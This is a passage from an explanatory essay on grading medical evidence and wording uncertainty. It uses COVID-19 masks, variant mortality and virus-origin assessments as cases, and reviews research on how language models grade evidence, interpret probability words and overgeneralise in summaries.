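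WHO's statement was narrower than it sounded. It was about healthy people in everyday life, and in the same guidance WHO accepted that there was some evidence for people who looked after the sick. Few members of the public would have noticed the qualification.

On 5 June WHO reversed its advice on masks. Its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) stated that there was still "no direct evidence" on masks for healthy people in the community. But it advised governments to encourage masks wherever the virus was spreading and people could not keep their distance, such as in shops and on public transport.

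Adding the word "direct" made the statement much more accurate, because there was indirect evidence, which WHO described. In trials at American university residences, masks may have reduced flu-like illness but had no visible effect on laboratory-confirmed influenza. A review of observational studies, which Derek Chu and colleagues published in *The Lancet* that month, linked masks to 85% lower odds of infection. Under GRADE, an effect that large can raise a rating by two levels. Chu and colleagues left the rating at low because the results were inconsistent and the studies were prone to bias. Most of the data also came from hospitals, many of them treating patients with the earlier diseases SARS and MERS.

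In GRADE's terms, WHO changed its recommendation far more than its rating of the evidence. The university trials were years old by April, so new evidence explains only part of the reversal. WHO cited signs that people without symptoms could spread the virus. In one Chinese study, 9 of 63 such people had infected someone else. WHO's other reasons included people's values and the difficulty of keeping a distance in many places.

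The same document recommended that health workers in affected areas wear a medical mask throughout their shifts, whether or not they were treating COVID-19 patients. WHO acknowledged that no study had evaluated this, but argued that the value people placed on preventing infections could outweigh the lack of evidence. GRADE allows this argument, but WHO could just as well have applied it to the public in April. A better reason to discourage masks then was that hospitals were running out of them, though this didn't apply to cloth masks.

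### Two trials and a review

Direct evidence began to arrive in November 2020, when Henning Bundgaard and colleagues published a Danish trial in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. That spring, when few Danes wore masks, they had randomly assigned about 6,000 adults to receive either 50 surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or neither. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8%) and 53 in the other (2.1%) had been infected. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.23, so the result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase in the odds of infection. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the risk, and fewer than half of the mask group reported wearing the masks fully as advised. The trial also measured only whether masks protect the wearer, while WHO's advice on cloth masks was mainly meant to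 protect other people.

In a trial published in *Science*, Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested masks in 600 Bangladeshi villages with about 342,000 adults. In half of the villages, they gave out free masks and had local leaders and staff promote them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. The share of adults who reported symptoms and then tested positive for antibodies was 0.76% in the control villages and 0.68% in the mask villages, a relative reduction of about 9%, with a confidence interval of 0% to 18%. Surgical masks did better than cloth ones, for which the effect was unclear. Among people over 60 in the villages given surgical masks, the reduction was 35%.

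This result is less secure than the size of the trial suggests. In a reanalysis, Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht (2022) pointed out that the staff knew which villages were getting masks and had enrolled significantly more people there. The numbers of confirmed cases were almost the same, 1,086 with masks and 1,106 without. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from dividing the cases in the mask villages by a larger population. If the extra people enrolled were unusually healthy, the benefit could be due to who was enrolled rather than to the masks.

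In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and 11 colleagues updated the Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. They found 12 trials that compared medical masks with no masks, most of them from before the pandemic. Nine of these, with 276,917 participants, reported flu-like or COVID-like illness, and their pooled risk ratio was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the pooled ratio from six trials was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). The reviewers rated both results as moderate certainty and concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". They also warned that the trials' high risk of bias and the participants' low use of masks made firm conclusions difficult.

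Many commentators took the review to show that masks don't work. Jefferson encouraged them, telling an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference. On 10 March Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called this an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and the results were inconclusive. It could not determine whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk. She also took some responsibility for the wording of the review's summary, which she said could be misinterpreted.

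### Grading the mask trials

Rating the trials with GRADE shows how Jefferson and Soares-Weiser could interpret the same numbers so differently. The trials are randomised, so the evidence on flu-like illness starts with a rating of high.

Risk of bias is a concern because the participants knew whether they had masks and mostly reported their own symptoms. People who expect protection may report fewer coughs, which would make masks look more effective than they are. But reviewers using Core GRADE should consider the direction of a bias. If the trials found little difference despite a bias in favour of masks, the bias strengthens that finding and is no reason to lower the rating. Inconsistency is a matter of judgment, because the trials' results fall on both sides of no effect but most of their confidence intervals overlap. Publication bias is hard to check because the usual statistical tests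 need at least ten trials and this pool has nine.

Whether to lower the rating for imprecision depends on how small a benefit matters. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, in another paper in the Core GRADE series, tell reviewers to choose the smallest difference that people would consider important. An estimate below that threshold counts as little or no effect, and an interval that crosses the threshold lowers the rating by one level. Suppose 100 people in every 1,000 would fall ill without masks. The pooled estimate is then 95 with masks, with an interval from 84 to 109. If the smallest benefit that matters is 10 fewer cases, the estimate of 5 fewer counts as little or no effect, and the rating drops to moderate because the interval includes 16 fewer, which matches the review's conclusion.

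But if the smallest benefit that matters is only 3 fewer cases, the same estimate counts as an important benefit whose size is uncertain. A low threshold is reasonable in an epidemic because small reductions compound. If masks cut the number of people each case infects by 10%, and nothing else changes, the tenth round of infections will be about a third of what it would have been (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). "Little or no difference" is therefore partly a judgment about what matters, and a user can't tell this from the phrase.

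Jefferson and Soares-Weiser disagree mainly about indirectness. For a health minister deciding whether to hand out and promote masks, the trials are fairly direct evidence, because low use is part of what happens when governments promote masks. They are quite indirect for someone who is about to visit a clinic and will certainly keep the mask on. The programme in Bangladesh persuaded only another 29 people in 100 to wear a mask properly. If the benefit rose in proportion to use, which it may not, a 9% reduction at that level would correspond to a reduction of about 30% with everyone going from no mask to a mask. For the clinic visitor's question, the rating should probably fall to low.

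The result for confirmed infections was weaker from the start. Cochrane's handbook suggests, as a very rough guide, lowering the rating when a confidence interval includes a risk ratio below 0.75 or above 1.25, and the interval for this result includes both. The reviewers lowered the rating by only one level in total, but another team could easily have lowered it by two.

A later trial from Norway gives some support to masks. Runar Solberg and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2024 that 8.9% of adults asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks had respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2% of the other participants. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so bias is again a concern, though this time it may have made masks look more effective. The trial did not find a clear effect on COVID-19.

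### No evidence, weak evidence and evidence of no effect

In the dispute over masks, people have used "no evidence" for at least three situations. In April 2020 nobody had run a trial of masks against COVID-19 in the community, so there was no direct evidence either way. After the Danish trial, the direct evidence was weak, because the confidence interval included both a large benefit and a moderate harm. Evidence of no effect would be an interval narrow enough to rule out any benefit that matters, such as 0.98 to 1.02 around a risk ratio of 1.00. No trial or pool of trials on masks has produced an interval close to that narrow.

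Researchers often blur the last two by reporting that a study found "no significant difference". This means only that the interval includes zero effect, and any trial will produce that result if it is small enough. If the Danish researchers had enrolled 60 people instead of 6,000, they would almost certainly have found no significant difference even if masks prevented half of all infections.

"There is no evidence that masks work" could mean that nobody has studied the question, or that researchers have looked for an effect and found none. When an adviser repeats the claim, the user is likely to assume the second meaning.

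### Whether GRADE suits an emergency

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, thought the demand for trials was the problem. In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (2020), which the BMJ published three days after WHO's April guidance, she and four colleagues used the precautionary principle to argue that governments should recommend masks without waiting for trials, because COVID-19 was a serious threat, masks were cheap, and even a partial effect could save many lives. They compared masks to parachutes, which people use without demanding a controlled trial.

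Greenhalgh and others later broadened the argument in *Adapt or die* (2022), contending that evidence-based medicine undervalues evidence about mechanisms. Engineers can measure how many particles a mask stops, and aerosol scientists can trace how a virus crosses a room. A reviewer who starts from trials may give this evidence little weight and report that nothing is known, even when physicists know a good deal. Trials also can't easily measure how well masks protect people other than the wearer, because those people may not be in the trial. In 2024 Greenhalgh, Raina MacIntyre and colleagues drew on more than 100 published reviews, as well as laboratory and other studies, and concluded that masks work when people wear them correctly and consistently.

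Graham Martin and three colleagues (2020) replied that precaution applies to the intervention as well as the disease. Advice to the whole population can do harm, for instance if people who feel protected stop keeping their distance, and it isn't cautious to assume such harms are negligible. In the summer of 2020, Carl Heneghan and Jefferson complained that governments had spent two decades preparing for a pandemic and still had not run the trials that would settle the matter.

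Advocates of trials can also point out that plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Such mechanisms supported the use of antiarrhythmic drugs and putting infants to sleep on their fronts, and both practices killed people. The mechanism for masks is firmer, but it doesn't establish how well masks work in everyday use. WHO noted that cloth fabrics filtered out between 0.7% and 60% of particles, and laboratory tests can't measure how often people will pull a mask down to talk.

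The comparison with parachutes is the weakest part of Greenhalgh's case, because GRADE already accounts for treatments like that. Guyatt and colleagues list several, including adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, whose effects are so dramatic that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile. Any effect masks have is much smaller, and modest effects are the easiest to misjudge without a trial.

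Her argument about the decision itself was stronger. Waiting for a trial is also a choice, and it carries risks when infections are doubling every few days. Some defenders of trials accept this. Oxman and colleagues, at the Norwegian institute that ran the 2024 mask trial, write that even compulsory measures may be justified in an emergency despite important uncertainty about their benefits and harms. But they say governments must admit the uncertainty and evaluate the measures, in randomised trials if possible. They argue that hiding the uncertainty distorts what is known and discourages the research that would reduce it.

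Much of the dispute over masks disappears if, as in GRADE, the certainty of the evidence is judged separately from the recommendation. In April 2020 the certainty of the evidence for masks was low at best, but a conditional recommendation to wear them was still defensible. WHO's critics were right about the recommendation, although their opponents were right that the evidence was poor. The two sides still disagree about how far laboratory evidence should raise a certainty rating. GRADE treats such evidence as indirect, which seems right for estimating how much illness a policy will prevent, but too strict if the question is only whether a well-fitting mask stops some of the virus.

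### How well language models judge evidence

A language model that grades evidence needs to detect the same weaknesses a reviewer would, such as small trials, unblinded patients, and intervals that include both benefit and harm. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) with a benchmark called MedEvidence. They turned 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into questions and gave 24 models the studies that the reviewers had used. A typical question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The models had to answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient.

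The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed 60% of the time. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they tended to give a definite answer that looked plausible. Their accuracy also fell steadily as the evidence became less certain. Neither extra medical training nor instructions to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence before answering removed this pattern, and the training lowered scores in most cases.

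Models also did worse when the individual studies did not point to the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, suggested the correct answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues see this as a lack of scepticism towards poor studies. That is probably part of the explanation, but they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study suggested, so the 92% partly reflects how consistent the model is with its own readings.

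The answer key is also flawed. When the reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference", the annotators recorded the answer as "no difference". This confuses weak evidence with evidence of no effect, a mistake a good adviser should avoid, and a model may sometimes have lost a mark for giving the more careful answer, "uncertain effect". For most of the studies, the models also had only the abstract, while Cochrane's reviewers would have read the whole paper.

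MedEvidence gave models the studies, whereas Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open models on claims alone. Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale. The models that returned usable grades scored about 22%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and showing them examples first didn't help. Without examples, six of the 22 returned no usable grades, either because they gave the same grade nearly every time or because they didn't follow the format.

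The classifier that Tayebi Arasteh trained on the models' activations was right about 47% of the time, but control tests suggest that it detected vocabulary, such as the typical phrasing of one source, rather than any general measure of how well researchers have supported a claim. A classifier given only the words of each claim did better, and combining the two was worse than using the words alone. When the activation classifier learned from two grading systems and had to predict grades in a third, its accuracy fell to chance. The signal was also clearest in the smallest model. These results give little reason to think that the models encode the strength of the evidence but leave it out of their answers.

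The experiment that found stated grades useless is a poor test of whether models could grade a body of evidence placed in front of them. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials. Tayebi Arasteh graded these claims by ranking the trials on an automatic score for risk of bias and dividing the ranking into bands. The models saw one sentence about a trial's result, without its size or design. A human expert in GRADE would probably have done badly too, since they could not tell from such a sentence whether the trial concealed its random assignments. The experiment does show that one should not ask these models to grade a bare claim.

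Neither study shows how well the best current systems would do. Tayebi Arasteh tested no closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and the strongest models in MedEvidence date from early 2025. Newer models may well read trials more carefully, but a user still can't tell from a stated grade whether the model worked through the studies or picked a word that seemed to fit.

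### What an adviser should disclose

The safest grade for an adviser to give is one that has already been published. Cochrane and many guideline bodies publish their ratings with reasons, and an adviser that can search the web can find them. It should name the body, the date and the outcome the rating covers. If it finds no published rating and judges the evidence itself, it should tell the user, because its own judgment deserves much less trust.

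Users learn little from a grade alone, though. "Moderate certainty" could describe strong trials with one flaw, or observational studies with a large effect. A description of the studies and the main reason for doubt would help most people more. The adviser should also give the estimate with its range, preferably as numbers of people, because a range that includes both benefit and harm shows that the question is open. When it finds no studies, it should say that nobody seems to have tested the claim, rather than "there is no evidence", which sounds like a negative result.

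If a user asks in 2026 whether masks work, an adviser could answer that trials of encouraging people to wear them found a small average effect or none, with a plausible range from about 16% fewer illnesses to 9% more. It should add that many people in those trials did not wear their masks, so the results may understate the effect for someone who does. In laboratory tests, masks stop some particles, but the amount depends heavily on the material. Cochrane rates the trial evidence as moderate certainty, but its editor-in-chief considers the results inconclusive. Given this evidence, whether to wear a mask on a crowded train depends on how much the user minds wearing one and how bad an infection would be. The adviser can help with that decision without claiming that the trials settle it.

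## Stating uncertainty in words and numbers

Cochrane's reviewers wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". Many readers will have taken "probably" to mean "more likely than not", but under GRADE it means that the evidence has moderate certainty. Several expert bodies have tried to prevent such misunderstandings by defining their terms, but they do not all define them in the same way.

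### Four official schemes

British intelligence analysts use the probability yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). American analysts have a similar scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. GRADE has standard phrases for the certainty of evidence but none for probability.

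| Scheme | Terms for probability | Terms for the strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK yardstick | Remote chance (up to about 5%), highly unlikely (10–20%), unlikely (25–35%), realistic possibility (40% to under 50%), likely or probable (55–75%), highly likely (80–90%), almost certain (95% or more) | High, moderate or low analytical confidence |
| US intelligence standard | Almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%), almost certain (95–99%) | High, moderate or low confidence |
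| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%), very unlikely (0–10%), unlikely (0–33%), about as likely as not (33–66%), likely (66–100%), very likely (90–100%), virtually certain (99–100%) | Five levels of confidence, from very low to very high |
| GRADE | None | "Reduces" (high certainty), "probably reduces" (moderate), "may reduce" (low), "the evidence is very uncertain" (very low) |

The same word can cover different ranges of probability. A 60% chance of rain is "likely" to a British or American analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors are supposed to choose the more informative term. The British ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers a chance of exactly 50%.

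GRADE's phrases also show the size of the effect through words such as "slightly". "Probably reduces slightly" means moderate certainty about a small benefit, while "may greatly reduce" means low certainty about a large one. A reader who doesn't know the scheme could easily think that "slightly" expresses doubt.

### Why some schemes keep probability and confidence apart

In the British scheme, analytical confidence is the soundness of the basis for a probability estimate, including how easily new information could change it. For example, if a coin may be bent and every degree of bias is equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1) / (n + 2). Before any tosses that is 50%, and ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12, or about 92%. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the chance is also 50%, but ten more heads raise it only to about 50.5%. The probability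 is enough for someone who has to bet on the next toss, but someone who can wait and watch more tosses also needs to know how easily the estimate could change.

American intelligence agencies have struggled to distinguish likelihood from confidence, according to a research paper written in 2019 and released by the National Intelligence University (2024). A flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes attached confidence levels to its judgments without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express their uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Agencies adopted different criteria, and sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level confused senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence.

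Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't completely solve the problem, because the quality of the evidence affects both. The National Intelligence University paper gives the invented example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. The paper calls this nonsensical, because an analyst with poor sources shouldn't be almost certain.

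IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, and derive a level of confidence from the two. They should normally give a likelihood only if confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only those two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows.

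This is a good rule for an AI adviser, which could otherwise express complete ignorance as "50%". But authors have found the IPCC's scheme hard to follow. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that critics found the scheme inconsistently applied and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

### How readers interpret the words

Publishing definitions does little to change how readers understand the words. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which made them too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

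According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of participants interpreted terms such as "very likely" as the IPCC does. The figure rose to 40% when the sentences also gave the numerical ranges, so most participants still misread the terms. Some of these misreadings may have been small, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 88% is only just outside the IPCC's range.

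The position of the numbers matters too. In an online experiment with American intelligence agencies' scale of probability terms, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without guidance and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the term. A table in a separate window and a note that appeared under the cursor did not help substantially. The IPCC (2016) published Budescu's proposal to give a default range with each term and let authors narrow it when the data justified it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

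The UK government prefers words because a figure such as 55% can make a judgment look more precise than it is. A range largely avoids this problem, and an AI adviser can easily add one in brackets if it has some basis for the numbers.

### A "realistic possibility" that a variant was deadlier

By January 2021, B.1.1.7, a variant of the COVID-19 virus first found in south-east England, was spreading faster than its predecessors. NERVTAG, a group of scientists that advises the British government on new respiratory viruses, considered whether it was also deadlier. Four teams had compared people who had the variant with people who had other strains. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that the variant raised the risk of death by 35% (95% confidence interval 8% to 68%). Imperial College London's estimates were similar, Public Health England's was 65%, and the University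 of Exeter's was 91%.

These results relied on much the same data, so they were less independent than they looked. The data covered only about 8% of the deaths in the period, and hospital records had not shown that patients with the variant were more likely to die. In a paper dated 21 January, NERVTAG concluded that there was "a realistic possibility" that the variant carried a higher risk of death. If the group was following the yardstick, as the phrase suggests, it thought the chance was between 40% and 50%.

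The next day Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, said at a press conference that there was "some evidence" that the variant "may be associated with a higher degree of mortality". Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, gave the example of 1,000 infected men in their sixties, of whom about 10 would die with the old virus and perhaps 13 or 14 with the new one. He stressed that the figures were very uncertain. Reports soon followed that the variant might be 30% deadlier.

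The figure of 13 or 14 was an estimate of the size of the effect if the effect was real, and nobody at the press conference said how likely that was. If there was a 45% chance of 13.5 deaths and a 55% chance that the number was still 10, the average forecast would have been 0.45 × 13.5 + 0.55 × 10, or about 11.6 deaths. The word "may" was accurate, but listeners could not tell from it whether the chance was 5% or 50%.

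On 11 February, with more data, NERVTAG changed its wording to "likely", which means 55% to 75% on the yardstick. In March, Robert Challen and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on 54,906 matched pairs of patients. Of the patients with the variant, 227 had died, compared with 141 of the others, and the estimated increase in risk was 64%. In *Nature*, Nicholas Davies and colleagues estimated a 61% increase from a much larger set of tests. A study of patients in two London hospitals found no difference in severity, but this is compatible with the other results if the variant put more people in hospital without making them more likely to die once there.

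The variant was almost certainly deadlier, but this doesn't show that NERVTAG was wrong in January. If its members judge many claims to be 45% likely, nearly half of those claims should prove true. The group had good reason to be cautious, since a bias in the shared data could have affected all four positive analyses, although one could argue that these analyses justified a stronger phrase than "realistic possibility".

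### The origin of the virus

Scientists have not settled whether COVID-19 came from an animal or from research in a laboratory. In a March 2021 report, a team of international and Chinese experts convened by WHO rated four possibilities. The team rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and direct spread from the original host, probably a bat, "possible to likely". It rated arrival on frozen food "possible" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely".

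The team attached no numbers to these terms. In IPCC reports, "extremely unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%, and little in the team's report could justify such a low figure, because the team had not audited the Wuhan laboratories. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said when the report appeared that it had not assessed the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. To a reader, "extremely unlikely" looked like the result of an investigation, but much of that investigation had not been done.

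In August 2021, US intelligence agencies published a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, thought with low confidence that natural exposure to an infected animal was the most likely explanation. The FBI thought with moderate confidence that a laboratory-associated incident was most likely, and three other agencies could not decide. In 2023 one of these three, the Department of Energy, came to favour a laboratory origin with low confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA did too. The CIA added that both explanations remained plausible.

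The reporting often gave the likelihood without the confidence. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the 2023 news under the headline "Lab Leak Most Likely Origin of Covid-19 Pandemic, Energy Department Now Says". The article mentioned the department's low confidence, but people who saw only the headline would not have known that, or that most agencies with a view still favoured a natural origin. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information website with a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19", although no US agency had publicly expressed more than moderate confidence in that explanation.

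It would have been just as misleading to report in 2021 that American intelligence had "concluded" that the virus came from an animal. "Most likely" with low confidence might mean a chance only slightly above 50%, based on evidence that a single new document could outweigh. Counting the agencies on each side doesn't help much either, because they drew on much of the same intelligence.

Others have given numbers. In March 2025 German newspapers reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%. Its evidence was secret, so outsiders could not judge the estimate. Experts in the small survey on the virus's origin gave a natural origin an average chance of 77% and a research accident 21%. These figures are at least clear enough to disagree with, though the few experts who answered may not be typical.

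In June 2025, a WHO advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that most of the available evidence pointed to SARS-CoV-2 having spread to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information it had requested, including early genetic sequences from patients and details of biosafety at the Wuhan laboratories. This wording is much better than that of 2021 because it separates where the evidence points from why it is incomplete.

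The IPCC's rule would suggest describing all this as limited evidence with low agreement, without giving a likelihood. ODNI, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The IPCC's approach seems safer for the public, because people can easily remember a likelihood but forget the confidence level that came with it. An adviser that does give a likelihood should say in the next sentence what evidence is missing, because that is more informative here than the words "low confidence".

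### What language models mean by "likely"

Language models learn probability words from people who use them inconsistently. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models what percentage each of 17 expressions conveyed in short contexts, and compared the answers with survey responses from 123 people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even".

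*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% while the reader takes it to mean about 65%. On the British yardstick, 80% is "highly likely" and 65% is "likely".

Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a suitable word for given data. In one question, it saw the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had to choose a phrase, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for how likely the next specimen was to be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance but was often inconsistent. Asking it to reason step by step improved only one of the four measures of consistency. The task is close to what an AI adviser does when it puts a study's figures into words, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

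Newer models are closer to people in how they interpret expressions of uncertainty. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People also disagree about that word, since some take it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance.

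A patient told by a model that side effects are "unlikely" will be too reassured if the model interprets the word as a higher probability than the patient does. This assumes that models use words the way they interpret them, so Petridis and colleagues also tested that. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that described it, then separately asked what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, and most of the other large models did almost as well. Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited vocabulary. With k evenly spaced values, the average error is at least 25/k points, or about 1.7 for the 15 values GPT-5.5 used. Four small models did worse than always answering 50, and one of them, Mistral-7B, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

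The strongest models attach fairly stable probabilities to uncertainty words, though not quite the ones readers do. But when they interpret someone else's words, those probabilities may shift with the statement being hedged. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Catarina Belem and colleagues that models assign a higher probability to a speaker's hedge when the model itself rates the statement as likely to be true. People do this too, but much less. A model summarising an expert who calls something "unlikely" could therefore change the strength of the expert's doubt to fit its own estimate.

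### Whether hedges track a model's confidence

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times. If two of ten new answers contradicted the sentence, the confidence was 0.8. For each hedge, they then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences in which it had used that hedge.

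Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. GPT-5's confidence in a new sentence differed by 0.11 on average from the usual value for its hedge. When Liu and Cohan took the usual value from a different set of questions, the gap rose to 0.26. The hedges also had similar values, so "I think" and "possibly" often expressed much the same confidence. Most models seemed to rank their expressions consistently across question sets, but this was partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but not much from which hedge they use.

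Hedges may still be more useful than numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of 80 models, found that the confidence expressed in the models' wording matched their accuracy better than the percentages they stated or the probabilities they assigned to their own words. A hedge can still be a rough guide, even if it is better than an overconfident percentage.

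Comparing repeated answers also measures only the model's uncertainty, not the field's. If a model's answer is always that nobody knows where COVID-19 came from, its answers never contradict each other and its measured confidence is 1. High confidence that the question is open is justified, but someone who read the score as confidence about the origin would be badly misled. For an unsettled question, the hedge should depend on the published evidence, and neither study tested whether it does.

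### Summaries that drop a study's limits

Models can also overstate a finding without using any probability word, by leaving out whom the researchers studied. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Several models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, made broader claims than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by human experts to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

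Much of the problem comes from generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Such a sentence doesn't specify which people, how many of them or in what study. A generic can be justified when many good trials support it, but a user can't tell from the sentence whether it summarises fifty trials or one.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) examined how different readers interpret such statements. In the study, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge. Readers rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate runs each.

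When findings were stated as generics, psychologists rated how widely they apply about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The difference was larger for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated a full point higher than laypeople did. A scientist may therefore mean a generic narrowly, and a model may then take it broadly and pass it on to a reader who also takes it broadly. The ratings don't prove that this is why models overgeneralise, since a model's survey answers may not reflect how it writes.

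The participants also chose what they thought was the best way to report a single significant result. Among the people, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek chose the "study suggests" version 56% of the time, but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often explaining that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. Many of the people also objected to "might" as uninformative, and one remarked that nobody needs a study to say that a treatment might work.

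In one case that Peters and Chin-Yee found, the original text said a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully", but DeepSeek's summary said it "is a safe and effective treatment option". Switching to the present tense turned a result in certain patients into a claim about patients in general. "Effective" also changed the meaning, because a surgeon can perform an operation successfully without helping the patient. And "treatment option" is close to a recommendation, which the original did not make.

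A correct version would be "In this study, doctors performed the procedure successfully, and it was safe for the patients they treated." The adviser should add how many patients there were and whether the researchers compared the procedure with another treatment. If the user wants to know whether the procedure works in general, the adviser needs a review of all the relevant studies. If the review found a benefit with low certainty, the adviser could write that the procedure "may help" and explain that "may" means the evidence is weak, not that the benefit is small.

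## How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Officials and scientists often leave uncertainty out of public statements because they fear admitting it will make people trust them less. In a November 2020 survey of 2,025 adults in England, about half thought public communication conveyed little or none of the uncertainty in the science (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists*).

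Experiments suggest that stating uncertainty usually does little harm to readers' trust, though much depends on how it is stated. Most of these experiments measure trust in a number separately from trust in the people who produced it. A reader who learns that a figure is uncertain should rely on it a little less, but has no obvious reason to think worse of the statisticians.

### Ranges and vague words

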